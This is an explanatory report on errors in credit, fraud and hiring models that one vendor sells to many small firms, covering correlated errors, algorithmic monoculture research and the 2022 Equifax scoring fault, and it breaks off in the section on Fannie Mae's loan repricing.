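# Errors in Models Shared by Many Small Firms: Who Finds, Fixes and Pays for Them

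## How one vendor's model comes to decide for thousands of firms

Lenders, shops, landlords and employers often make decisions about people with a model that another company built. A model here is any procedure that turns data about a person or a payment into a prediction, from a decades-old points table for credit applications to a large neural network. One company may sell the same model to thousands of firms, many of them small, so a defect in it, called a shared error, can produce wrong decisions at all of them at once. Unlike a mistake inside a single firm, a shared error involves at least two companies, and it is often unclear which of them can find it, which can stop it, which has to correct past decisions and which pays.

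Suppose someone applies to a small lender for £3,000 to replace a car. The lender's software sends the applicant's name, address and date of birth to a company that keeps credit records and sells scores. A second later, the company returns a score of 630. The score is a prediction of whether the applicant will repay, and on this scale a higher number means repayment is more likely. The lender has set its software to approve applicants who score 640 or above, so the software declines the application, and nobody at the lender looks at it.

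The company that sells the score is the vendor, a firm that builds or runs a model and sells its use to other firms. The lender is the deployer, a firm that uses the vendor's model to make decisions about its own customers or applicants. The applicant is the affected person. The cut-off is the score at which a deployer changes its decision, which is 640 in this case.

Suppose a fault at the vendor took 25 points off the applicant's score, which should have been 655. The vendor calculated the wrong score, but the lender made the decision to refuse. Another lender with a cut-off of 600 would have approved the applicant despite the fault, and one with a cut-off of 660 would have refused even with the correct score. So the damage from one fault depends on cut-offs that the vendor does not set and may not know. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias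 Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, describe a similar effect in hiring, where software that reads CVs can show no bias by itself but still contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and threshold.

Real chains are often longer. A lender may feed the bought score into its own model, and a landlord may buy a tenant report that already contains the score. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Pluralism* that the output of one decision point is often an input to the next. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, call the supplier in each link upstream and the recipient downstream, so a tenant-screening company is downstream of the credit bureau and upstream of the landlord.

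### Five ways a model reaches a firm

The lender in the example pays the vendor for each score, and the vendor holds both the data and the model. The lender sees only the query it sent and the score it received, perhaps with a few standard reasons. It usually knows the product's name, but not whether the vendor has recently changed the code behind it.

A hosted service runs on the vendor's servers and processes the deployer's own data. For example, an online shop sends each order, with the delivery address and card and device details, to a fraud-detection company, which returns a risk score. Both companies see the inputs. If the vendor runs one current version for everybody, an update reaches every deployer as soon as it goes live. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that such an update can introduce new errors into a product without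 the deploying firm knowing or being able to reverse the change.

With installed software, the vendor ships a package that the deployer runs on its own machines. The deployer can check the release number and delay an update. The vendor doesn't see the inputs or the results, and may know only roughly which release each customer runs.

Some small firms never deal with the vendor. They buy a loan-management or shop-management system from a reseller that has adjusted the vendor's model and built it into the product. The vendor knows the base model, the reseller knows its own changes, and the small firm may not know there is a vendor behind the reseller. EU law covers part of this situation. The EU AI Act treats a downstream party that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026).

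A developer can also publish a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, for anyone to download. The deployer then knows exactly which file it runs and can keep that file indefinitely. If the developer finds a defect, it can post a corrected file, but it has no customer list and cannot update or withdraw the copies already downloaded.

The table gives the usual position on each route. Contracts can change it.

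| Route | Who sees the inputs | Who knows the version | Who sees the outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score bought per query | Vendor; the deployer sees only what it sent and any report it buys with the score | Vendor | Deployer; the vendor learns of repayments if lenders report them |
| Hosted service | Vendor and deployer | Vendor; the deployer, if the vendor announces changes | Deployer; the vendor, if the deployer sends results back |
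| Installed software | Deployer | Deployer knows the release number, vendor knows what is in it | Deployer |
| Model adapted by a reseller | Deployer, and the reseller if it hosts the product | Vendor and reseller, each in part | Deployer, sometimes the reseller |
| Downloaded weights | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |

One outcome is missing on every route. Nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, because the loan never existed.

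Companies could fill some of the other gaps by talking to each other, but mostly they don't. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) attributes this in most cases to commercial confidentiality, and adds that a supplier may not know it has created a risk. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that no single party could see enough to audit a whole hiring system even if everyone cooperated. They base this on a review of research and law on hiring tools, where one product may combine parts from several vendors. The claim looks too strong for a plain credit score. A vendor and a lender have no routine reason to pool their records, but if they did, they would have the inputs, the model version, the score, the cut-off and the decision.

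### Why small firms buy

A lender that makes 500 loans a year and sees 4% of them go bad has 20 bad loans to learn from. That is far too few to estimate how income, existing debts, past arrears and a dozen other things each relate to repayment, or to test a model that somebody else built. If the model got worse and the true rate of bad loans rose to 5%, the lender would expect 25 bad loans instead of 20, but chance alone typically moves the yearly count by four or five. A vendor that pools the records of a thousand such lenders has 20,000 bad loans a year. It could detect the same rise in a few weeks' lending, once those loans had had time to go bad.

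Building a model also takes staff and money. Someone has to prepare the data, fit the model, check it against discrimination law and keep it up to date, and a firm of fifteen people has nobody to spare for that. Cen and colleagues attribute the general pattern to specialisation: each organisation concentrates on what it does well, which makes the whole more efficient but leaves firms dependent on one another.

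Buying is probably the right decision for most small firms, because a model fitted to 20 bad loans would make more mistakes than the vendor's. But buying weakens their bargaining position afterwards. Hopkins and colleagues describe suppliers whose non-negotiable terms disclaim responsibility, and switching costs high enough to deter even well-resourced buyers.

### How much firms depend on bought models

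The most recent figures come from the fourth survey of AI in UK finance by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026), published on 26 October, reports that third-party AI made up 53% of high-materiality systems, up from 35% in 2024.

The 53% is the share of top-rated AI systems that came from outside suppliers, based on each firm's report of the systems it uses and how much each one matters. It does not directly measure the share of firms, customers or decisions affected. The regulators' previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), defined materiality as a rating of a use's impact, which could reflect the money at stake, the number of customers, the weight of the model in business decisions and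 the possible effect on the firm's solvency. Most of these factors concern the impact on the firm, so a tool that wrongly turns away a few hundred applicants could get a low rating if it does not noticeably reduce the firm's profits.

High-materiality systems are also rare. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, puts them at around 7% of all reported systems, down from 16% in 2024, although their number rose. Those bought from outside suppliers therefore make up a little under 4% of all reported systems. Outside suppliers provided 39% of all systems, so a bought system was about 1.8 times as likely as an in-house one to be rated high-materiality. In 2024 the two were almost equally likely to get that rating. Firms now buy a larger share of the systems they consider important, though the two regulators warned that changes in the sample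 and the questions limit comparison between years.

This may not describe small firms well. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the sample as 196 firms, of which 105 completed the full questionnaire. Taking part was voluntary, according to *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), a note by the law firm Burges Salmon that encouraged firms to reply. Wraight adds that ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems, while almost half the firms reported ten or fewer, so the 53% is weighted towards a few heavy users. A small lender that buys an ordinary credit score may not think of it as AI and may leave it off the list. Small lenders probably rely on vendors more than the survey average suggests, though I can't estimate by how much.

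It is also hard to tell from the survey how many firms share one model, because fifty lenders using the same fraud score would presumably report fifty systems. The closest figure is that the three most-named model suppliers accounted for 44% of all the model suppliers firms named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. Cen and colleagues have tried to map supplier links more widely, using over 13,000 public documents. But they started from 36 makers of large AI models, none of them a credit bureau, and public documents leave out private deals.

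In the 2026 survey, only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves, and 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts. When the regulators asked about difficulties in governance, 54% chose applying their model-risk principles to vendors' models. These respondents are banks and insurers, most of them with specialist staff, and a letting agent has fewer resources for assessing the systems it buys.

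### Four kinds of error

A faulty release is a change to the model or its code that makes scores wrong from a specific moment, as a coding fault at the US credit bureau Equifax did in spring 2022. The remedy is comparatively simple because the vendor can restore the earlier version (a rollback) and rerun the affected cases on it to see what each score should have been.

A wrong input is an error in the data rather than in the model. For example, a file may list monthly incomes in the column for yearly incomes, or one person's arrears may be entered on another person's record. Bad data from the vendor affect every firm that uses the model, while bad data from one shop's own till system affect only that shop. Restoring an older version of the model does not fix this kind of error. Someone has to correct the data and run the scores again.

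Gradual drift happens when conditions change from those in the data the vendor used to train the model. A fraud tool trained when few customers ordered from abroad will flag more and more honest customers as foreign orders become common. Because the error did not begin on a particular day, no one can draw up an exact list of decisions to reopen.

Built-in bias is in the model from the start, perhaps because the training data included few recent immigrants and the model scores them too low as a result. The software runs as its makers wrote it. An earlier version may be no better, and until somebody builds a new model, there is no correct score to compare with the wrong one.

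All four differ from an outage, in which the vendor's service stops responding. During an outage, the lender's screen shows a fault message, staff call the vendor within minutes, and applications wait or go to a person for review. A wrong score arrives in the same format and at the same speed as a right one, so the 630 in the example would have looked ordinary to anyone at the lender who saw it. Some deployers set their software to decline applications whenever no score arrives. An outage then causes wrong refusals, but the log records the reason. The distinction also matters for oversight, because the four suppliers that the UK Treasury has designated as critical to the financial system are large cloud companies, whose most visible failures are outages.

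### The steps of repair

Correcting a shared error takes seven steps, which overlap in practice. For example, a careful vendor will often stop the model before fully tracing the fault.

1. Notice: someone establishes that the scores are wrong.
2. Trace: someone finds the cause, the dates, and the deployers and people that the error reached.
3. Stop: the vendor or the deployer takes the faulty version out of use.
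4. Notify: those who know tell the deployers, the regulators and the affected persons.
5. Redo: the vendor recalculates the scores, and the deployers reopen the decisions that would have gone the other way.
6. Compensate: someone pays for losses that a new decision cannot undo, such as a flat that has gone to another tenant.
7. Verify: someone checks that the new scores are right and that the corrections reached the people concerned.

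Hopkins and colleagues sort responses to harm into four types: recourse halts it, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention acts before it occurs. Stopping, redoing and compensating correspond to the first three, and verifying partly serves prevention. The scheme has no separate category for noticing, tracing and notifying. Shared errors require one because the company that can see the fault and the company that can see the people affected are usually different.

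The fifth step shows which records have to be kept. To redo the £3,000 decision, somebody needs the faulty score of 630, the corrected score of 655, and the cut-off of 640 that the lender applied that day. The vendor can supply the two scores if it kept the data as they were at the time, but only the lender has the cut-off. If the lender has since changed the cut-off without recording the old one, nobody can tell from the corrected score whether the applicant should have had the loan.

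## How sharing a model turns scattered mistakes into simultaneous ones

A small firm that replaces its own rules with a vendor's model will usually make fewer mistakes, but it will make them at the same time as the vendor's other customers. If two lenders each use their own rules, one may well correctly judge an applicant whom the other misjudges. If both buy the same score, a fault in it can lead them to misjudge the same people on the same day. Researchers call these linked mistakes correlated errors. They use the term algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models with common parts. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if every field holds the same species.

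### How many firms one fault reaches

Let N be the number of firms and p the probability that any one of them has a defective model in a given year. The expected number of firms with a defect is Np. The variance, which measures how widely that number swings around its average, is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

Here r is the correlation between the defects of two firms. It is 0 when a defect at one firm makes a defect at another no more likely, and 1 when either all the firms have a defect or none does. If the correlation differs between pairs of firms, r is the average over all pairs. The term Np(1 − p) is the variance for unrelated firms, and the part in square brackets accounts for each firm's correlation with the N − 1 others.

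The table shows the formula's results for 4,000 firms with p = 1%. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far a year's count typically is from the average.

| Where the firms get their models | r | Expected firms with a defect | Standard deviation | What the years look like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each builds its own | 0 | 40 | about 6 | Nearly always between 20 and 60 firms |
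| Ten vendors with 400 customers each | about 0.1 | 40 | about 126 | None in nine years out of ten, otherwise usually 400 |
| One vendor | 1 | 40 | about 398 | None in 99 years out of 100, then all 4,000 |

Even weak correlations matter in a large market. A correlation of 0.01 between any two firms would be very hard to notice, but the formula multiplies it by 3,999, which raises the standard deviation from 6 to about 40.

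The comparison is a little unfair to vendors, because it gives them the same defect rate as a firm that builds its own model. If a vendor's testing cut p to 0.1%, the expected number of affected firms would fall to 4 a year and the standard deviation to about 126. The firms would be far better off on average, but any fault would still reach all 4,000 of them. Forty affected firms spread over a year would be a steady workload for whoever has to correct the errors, but when 4,000 are affected at once, they all need the vendor's help in the same week, and each has its own past decisions to reopen.

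### When every lender refuses the same person

Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of sound applicants, meaning people who would have repaid. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse a given sound applicant is 0.1 to the fifth power, or 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same model and cut-off, the chance is 1 in 10. The table shows what happens to 100,000 sound applicants who each try all five lenders.

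| Wrong refusals per applicant | Applicants, independent errors | Applicants, one common model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 59,049 | 90,000 |
| 1 | 32,805 | 0 |
| 2 | 7,290 | 0 |
| 3 | 810 | 0 |
| 4 | 45 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 10,000 |

Both columns add up to 50,000 wrong refusals. With independent errors, about 41% of sound applicants are wrongly refused at least once, but nearly all of them can borrow from another lender. With a common model, most are never wrongly refused, but 10,000 cannot borrow at all. Critics of monoculture call this systemic exclusion, meaning that all or nearly all the decision-makers in a field reject the same person.

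Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject this argument. They point out that examples with a fixed cut-off assume more opportunities when models differ. In the table, 99,999 sound applicants can get a loan when lenders use different models, and 90,000 can when they share one. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without whichever algorithms employers use, because an employer that cannot get its first choice hires the next candidate. They extend the point to lending because lenders have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend.

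That is a good reply about how a market settles over years, but it is much weaker for a fault that lasts three weeks. If a vendor's bug pushes scores down, a lender whose software declines everyone below 640 does not lower its cut-off in response, and it may not know there is a bug. Until somebody notices, it makes fewer loans, as the fixed cut-off example assumes. The reply also concerns how many people go without loans. Even if a lender did make up the shortfall, it would do so by lending to other people, which doesn't help the person it wrongly refused.

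Critics also fear that one biased model could shut out a whole social group, since a single model is more likely to be biased against that group than all ninety different ones are. Hedden and Raghavan answer that people can lose out without coming last in anybody's ranking. Ninety employers could all rank someone second and each hire a different favourite. Which arrangement is riskier depends on the available algorithms. If every one puts some group at the bottom, sharing one is worse. If none does, a shared algorithm cannot exclude a whole group, but a mixture still can. Hedden and Raghavan add that sharing makes discrimination easier to trace, because outcomes depend on a single ranking.

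Another worry is that a common model leaves the same people out year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent performance, so its rankings change. Their reply is weaker when an input is wrong. If a credit file holds somebody else's arrears, nothing the applicant does will remove them, and every lender that buys the score gets the same mistake. Critics could also say that a shared model leaves applicants little room to improve their chances through effort, or that it gives them a single target to game. Hedden and Raghavan find considerations on both sides. For example, wealthier people can afford to make more applications, which helps them more when the models differ.

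### One score error, different cut-offs

Lenders that share a score rarely all use the same cut-off, so a fault in the score can harm different applicants at different lenders. With the earlier example of a fault that takes 25 points off every score, a lender wrongly declines people whose correct score is at its cut-off or up to 24 points above it. Anyone with a higher correct score still passes, and anyone with a lower one would have been declined anyway.

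| Correct score | Faulty score | Lender with cut-off 600 | Lender with cut-off 640 | Lender with cut-off 660 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 610 | 585 | Wrongly declines | Declines anyway | Declines anyway |
| 655 | 630 | Approves | Wrongly declines | Declines anyway |
| 670 | 645 | Approves | Approves | Wrongly declines |
| 700 | 675 | Approves | Approves | Approves |

The fault reverses decisions for different applicants at each lender, so each lender would have a different list of people to contact. The applicant with a correct score of 655 loses one lender but still has another, while the applicant with 610 loses the only one available. Different cut-offs therefore protect people with middling or good scores but do little for those who only just qualify at the most lenient lender. If all three lenders used 640, everyone between 640 and 664 would go from three possible loans to none.

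If a fault raised scores instead, lenders would approve people they meant to refuse, and the lenders would bear the first losses.

The harm from a shared error also depends on how each firm uses the score. Jain and colleagues use Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks, which treats a decision point as severe if it affects many people and opportunities and if it excludes people outright instead of merely counting against them. An automatic cut-off excludes people outright. A lender that responds to a low score by checking payslips creates a weaker bottleneck, and will approve some applicants who were wrongly scored.

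Small errors can also change what happens to people afterwards. In *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, Duarte and Fonseca (2026) compared consumers on either side of a 14-day limit that affects whether an inquiry on a credit file counts as an additional one. An additional counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. Defaults then rose by 3.2 percentage points over two years among people with earlier negative marks on their records, but did not rise among people with clean records. For some borrowers, then, a score that is wrongly low may become partly right, which makes the error harder to find because the vendor's repayment data will seem to confirm it.

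### Measuring whether failures fall on the same people

The five lenders give a simple way to measure the problem, which is to compare how often everybody fails the same person with how often chance alone would produce that. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned this into a measure of what they call outcome homogenization:

H = (share of people whom every model fails) ÷ (the models' failure rates multiplied together)

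An H of 1 means that failures overlap as much as independent failures would, and a higher value means that they fall on the same people more often. H is 1 for the five lenders with independent errors and 0.1 ÷ 0.00001, or 10,000, for the common model. Dividing by the failure rates largely separates overlap from accuracy, so H can be high even for very accurate models.

The researchers tested whether sharing parts makes models fail the same people. In one set of tests, they used records of 1,000 German credit contracts and US census data to train several models, either on exactly the same records or on separate records from the same source. Shared records generally gave higher values of H, but error rates were almost identical, so comparing the models on accuracy alone would have missed the difference. There were exceptions, and the gap closed as the training sets grew. The overlap in failures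 was also much stronger for individuals than for racial groups, where H stayed close to 1, so checking only group averages can miss it.

Results for shared foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to particular tasks, were mixed. With photographs of celebrities, models built from scratch failed the same people more often than models built on a shared foundation model, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suspect that the foundation model's much broader training data kept the adapted models from picking up quirks of the celebrity photographs. For both images and text, adding only a small new final layer to the foundation model made errors overlap more than retraining the whole model did.

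Most of these tests involved tasks very unlike lending, and the models in a set did different tasks from one another, such as spotting earrings and spotting necklaces. The results still suggest that two products built on one base model may or may not fail the same customers, depending on how the resellers changed it. By contrast, two lenders that buy the same finished score get the same errors.

### What happened to real applicants

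The best field evidence comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a vendor that screens job applicants by how they play online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. pymetrics generally trained a separate model for each client, but most of the games were the same across clients, and it reused an applicant's results for 330 days. A model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. On average, the models did not recommend about 42% of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those applications further.

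Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had rejected 42% of its applicants and the decisions had been independent, those shares would have been about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough because people who apply to many positions may choose stricter ones. The researchers used each position's actual rejection rate and still found far more people rejected everywhere they applied than chance would produce.

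The researchers then ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. The least successful applicant passed 52. But when the researchers limited each applicant to jobs that similar applicants had tried, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Rejection by every model is not always an error. The researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were, and some of those no model recommended may have been unsuited to the jobs. For comparison, they used an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US firms. In that experiment, applicants were rejected by every firm they applied to as often as chance would predict. The comparison is of limited help because the economists had designed the fictitious applicants to be equally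 appealing, so real differences between people could not cause overlap in rejections.

The same data show how pooling a vendor's results can hide a problem. US guidelines treat a hiring procedure as suspect if a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, which passes. When each position was tested separately, 10.6% failed for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. A vendor that checks only its overall totals could miss an error concentrated at some of its clients.

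The evidence from credit is more about shared standards than shared mistakes. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, working paper, revised May 2026) studies the spread of automated mortgage approval systems in the United States in the 1990s. The systems let households borrow more. They also gave different lenders a common set of credit standards, and house prices in different places began to move more closely together. So shared software can make lenders act alike enough to affect the wider economy, even when it works as intended.

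### Why a more accurate shared model can make decisions worse

Sharing a model can do harm even when the model has no fault. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that firms can make worse decisions overall when they all adopt a model that is more accurate than their own judgement.

In an invented example, two shops each want to hire one person from three candidates, Ana, Ben and Cal, who are worth 10, 2 and 1 to either shop. The shops hire in random order. Each shop's manager ranks the candidates correctly 80% of the time and puts Ana last the other 20%. An algorithm available to both shops makes the same mistake 10% of the time.

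If both shops rely on their managers, Ana goes without a job only when both managers misjudge her, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If both use the algorithm, a single mistake costs her both jobs, which happens 10% of the time. The shops' combined average value is 11.64 with the managers and 11.10 with the algorithm. The table gives the average value to one shop, depending on which method it and its rival use.

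| This shop uses | Rival uses its manager | Rival uses the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its manager | 5.82 | 5.51 |
| The algorithm | 6.31 | 5.55 |

A shop does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and each ends up with 5.55 when it could have had 5.82.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem covers two firms that each hire one person, and it needs two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the person a ranking puts first must on average be better than the person it puts second. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose, even though they would be better off if both relied on their own people's rankings.

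The proof starts with an algorithm as good as the human evaluators. If a firm's rival uses the algorithm, the firm prefers its own evaluator, because an independent opinion can catch the rival's mistakes. As the algorithm improves, the firm eventually becomes indifferent between the two. At that point, both firms would do better if each used its own evaluator than if they shared the algorithm, because each would face a weaker rival.

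The theorem does not cover every accurate algorithm. In the example, an algorithm that misjudged Ana less than 4% of the time would beat the two managers. Hedden and Raghavan add that human evaluators share prejudices, so their mistakes are not independent either, which shrinks the advantage of separate judgements. They also cite later work showing that if firms can choose freely between shared and independent methods, the best possible total is at most twice the total the firms reach, and the gap is usually much smaller.

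They reply that a shared model can itself combine many estimates. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, they compared firms with separate noisy estimates, firms with one common estimate, and firms that all used the average of the separate estimates. The average did best, the separate estimates came close behind, and the single common estimate was some way further back. They doubt anyone could build such a combined model in practice, because someone would have to make all the separate estimates first. And if a faulty release introduces a bug in the step that averages the estimates, every firm still receives the same wrong score.

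Hedden and Raghavan think the best objection to monoculture is that it may stop people learning. They prove, for a simple model of repeated choices, that people who share all their information are more likely than separate groups to miss the better option over a long enough time. The shared group can give up on an option after a run of bad luck, while one of the separate groups may keep trying it. They reply that large online platforms already experiment on purpose, and that hiring forces firms to try lower-ranked people. The objection has some force for credit. If every lender refuses recent immigrants because a score rates them too low, nobody collects the repayments that would prove the score wrong, as a single lender with a lower cut-off would.

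Competition may also make lenders less alike. *Equilibrium Spillover of Big Data* (Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat, 2025), a preliminary draft, models a credit market in which initially identical lenders invest in technology to make fewer screening mistakes. In equilibrium, the lenders differ in how well they screen, and the market splits according to how hard borrowers are to assess. This result is theoretical, and the lenders in the model can afford to invest, unlike most fifteen-person firms that buy a score per query.

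### Whether firms can get independent errors back

Even if firms buy from different vendors, their models may still make the same mistakes. According to elmerdata's blog post *Algorithmic Monoculture*, researchers who tested more than 350 language models in 2025 found that on one benchmark, when two models both missed a question, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The overlap was strongest among the largest and most accurate models.

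Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, found something similar in a simulated freight market. Fifty software agents, built on language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, chose among twenty hauliers. On the first day, every vendor's model chose the same haulier most often, and that haulier received up to 76% of the requests. Mixing the three vendors had no clearly detectable effect on how concentrated the choices were, but showing each haulier's remaining capacity cut the concentration by a third. Credit scores fitted to different bureaus' records may be less alike than these language models' choices, but a lender that changes vendor to avoid shared errors should still compare the two scores on its own past applicants before relying on the change.

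A vendor could instead give its customers different models. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask how well this can work when the vendor has only one set of training data, in *Monoculture Robust Learning*. They want k models that are each accurate, with only a small chance that all k misjudge the same person.

Their first theorem proves that, in the worst case, the training data needed must grow with the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the acceptable chance that all k models fail a person. Suppose creditworthy people of some unusual kind make up 1 in 1,000 applicants. A training set of 1,000 records will contain none of them about 37% of the time, and then none of the k models can learn from the data that such people repay. With 5,000 records, the chance of this falls to 0.7%. Each further tenfold reduction takes about 2,300 more records, however many models the vendor builds.

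Other mistakes come from chance inside the training process, such as the random starting point. Here a vendor can do better by training again on the same data. The theorem uses two quantities. One is q, the chance that a single model misjudges a given person, which must be below one half. The other is ρ (rho), which limits how often the verdict on that person changes when the training data are replaced by a fresh sample but the random choices stay the same. For a share of at least 1 − √ρ of possible training sets, the chance that all k models misjudge the person is at most

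(2q + √ρ)^k

If q = 10%, as with the five lenders, and ρ = 1%, then for at least 90% of training sets the chance that all five models fail the person is at most 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. This limit is far below the 1 in 10 chance of failure with a common model, but far above the 1 in 100,000 chance that five independent models all fail.

Training methods stable enough to give such a small ρ need very large amounts of data. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a vendor that doesn't need this stability for other reasons should usually split a larger data set and train each model on its own part. They suggest that splitting may be worth some loss of accuracy where a joint failure would be disastrous, such as in loan approvals.

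A vendor that did this would have to test and maintain five models instead of one, and explain to customers why they get different scores for the same person. The method also deals only with errors that arise in training. A coding fault in the software that prepares the applicant's data for all five models would still mislead all five lenders.

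## The Equifax scoring error of 2022 and other credit-model failures

Equifax is one of the three big US credit bureaus, which keep credit records and sell scores. For about three weeks in spring 2022, a coding fault caused one of its servers to send out wrong scores. More than four years later, a court still has not decided whether to approve compensation for about four million people.

### A server stuck on one date

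A bureau produces a score in two stages. Software first reads a person's credit file and calculates attributes, such as the age of the oldest account or the number of credit applications in the past month. A formula then turns the attributes into a score. The best-known formulas in the US come from the company FICO.

In its *Consent Order* (2025), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer finance, found that Equifax put "test code" into its live Online Model Server on 17 March 2022. Many attributes depend on the current date, but from then on the server calculated some of them from a fixed date.

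Suppose the server treated every day as 1 January 2022, and a formula counted late payments over the past 24 months. The formula would still count a payment missed in February 2020, which should have dropped out by mid-March 2022, and this would lower the score. It could also overlook a payment missed in February 2022, which would raise the score. The same fault therefore lowered some people's scores and raised others'.

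Some customers bought finished scores from Equifax. Others bought attributes and ran models on them, so the faulty release gave those models wrong inputs and caused errors in scores that Equifax never calculated. Equifax could recalculate a FICO score itself, but a lender with its own model would have needed to get the corrected attributes and rerun the model.

The credit files stayed correct, as Equifax (2022) stressed in a statement that August, so the people affected had almost no way to spot the fault. US law lets people dispute wrong information in their credit files, but anyone who checked their file after being refused credit would have found nothing to dispute.

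### Three weeks to fix, nine weeks to tell lenders

Equifax began investigating on 22 March, five days after the code change. It fixed part of the problem on 6 April and the rest on 8 April. These dates come from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), the state's settlement with the company. The settlement gives no reason for the start of the investigation, so it is unclear whether Equifax's own checks or a customer's complaint prompted it. Lenders kept receiving wrong scores for the 15 days between the start of the investigation and the first fix.

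Equifax took much longer to tell lenders. National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022), a trade press report of 27 May, cited a source in the credit-report resale business. The source said Equifax first notified lenders about a week earlier, roughly six weeks after the fix and nine weeks after the fault began. Mark Begor, Equifax's chief executive, told investors in June that the company had been working with customers for five or six weeks, so some may have heard a little sooner. The trade report added that Equifax was not notifying consumers at the time.

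The delay probably mattered because a US mortgage commonly takes about six weeks from application to closing. A lender that learned of the fault on 8 April could have rescored most of its open applications before the borrowers signed. By late May, many of those borrowers had signed at the wrong price, and applicants the lender had refused had gone elsewhere or given up.

### Why the counts run from 139,000 to 4 million

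In 2022 Equifax compared the scores and attributes it had sent out with those the corrected software would have produced. The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), which sets the terms of a $100 million settlement with consumers, calls this comparison the OMS Analysis, after the Online Model Server, and uses it to define the people the settlement covers. The CFPB also took its main counts from Equifax's own work. The figure of 4 million is an estimate by the consumers' lawyers, published in DiCello Levitt's *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting Class Action* (2026). The published numbers differ mainly because each covers a different group.

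| Count | Whom it covers | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 4 million | People for whom Equifax reported a score or attribute that was wrong by any amount, in either direction | DiCello Levitt |
| Over 600,000 | People whose score was at least 10 points too low | CFPB |
| Fewer than 300,000 | People seeking credit whose score moved by 25 points or more, up or down | Equifax |
| 139,000 | People whose score was at least 25 points too low | CFPB |

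The company's figure of 300,000 and the regulator's figure of 139,000 are therefore compatible. If both cover the same population, up to about 160,000 people had scores that were at least 25 points too high. Some of them may have received loans that lenders would otherwise have refused.

None of the four figures gives the number of people whose score fell by any amount, but state figures allow a rough estimate. Equifax told Pennsylvania that about 51,000 of its residents seeking credit had a lower score because of the fault. National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* reports that the company's estimate for New York was about 76,000. Pennsylvania has about 3.9% of the US population and New York about 6%, so each figure implies roughly 1.3 million people nationwide, assuming the fault affected other states at the same rate.

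Pennsylvania also objected that Equifax had left out soft inquiries, which are credit checks that do not affect a person's score. That gap looks small, because New York's attorney general included soft inquiries and arrived at just over 77,000.

The effect varied between lenders. In mortgages, Equifax told resellers that about 88% of the scores from the server were right, fewer than 9% had changed by 10 points or less, and fewer than 1% had changed by more than 20. A senators' letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren cites a big bank where 18% of applicants had wrong scores, with an average swing of 8 points, and a large car lender where several thousand applicants had changes of at least 25 points.

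Nobody has published how many credit decisions the fault reversed. Equifax said that only a small number of people may have received a different credit decision, while the CFPB concluded that thousands may have been offered worse terms. Equifax could not have worked out the number without knowing each lender's cut-offs. If one in fifty of the 600,000 people whose scores were at least 10 points too low fell below a lender's cut-off because of the error, lenders made 12,000 wrong decisions.

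### Repricing the loans that lenders made

Fannie Mae made the most systematic correction, although it neither calculated the scores nor dealt with the borrowers. It is a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders and charges them a fee that depends partly on the borrower's credit score. On 1 June 2022 it alerted its lenders that the fault might have affected about 12% of the scores issued in the period (Fannie Mae, 2022). It issued detailed instructions on 24 June in *Equifax Coding Issue* (Fannie Mae, 2022).

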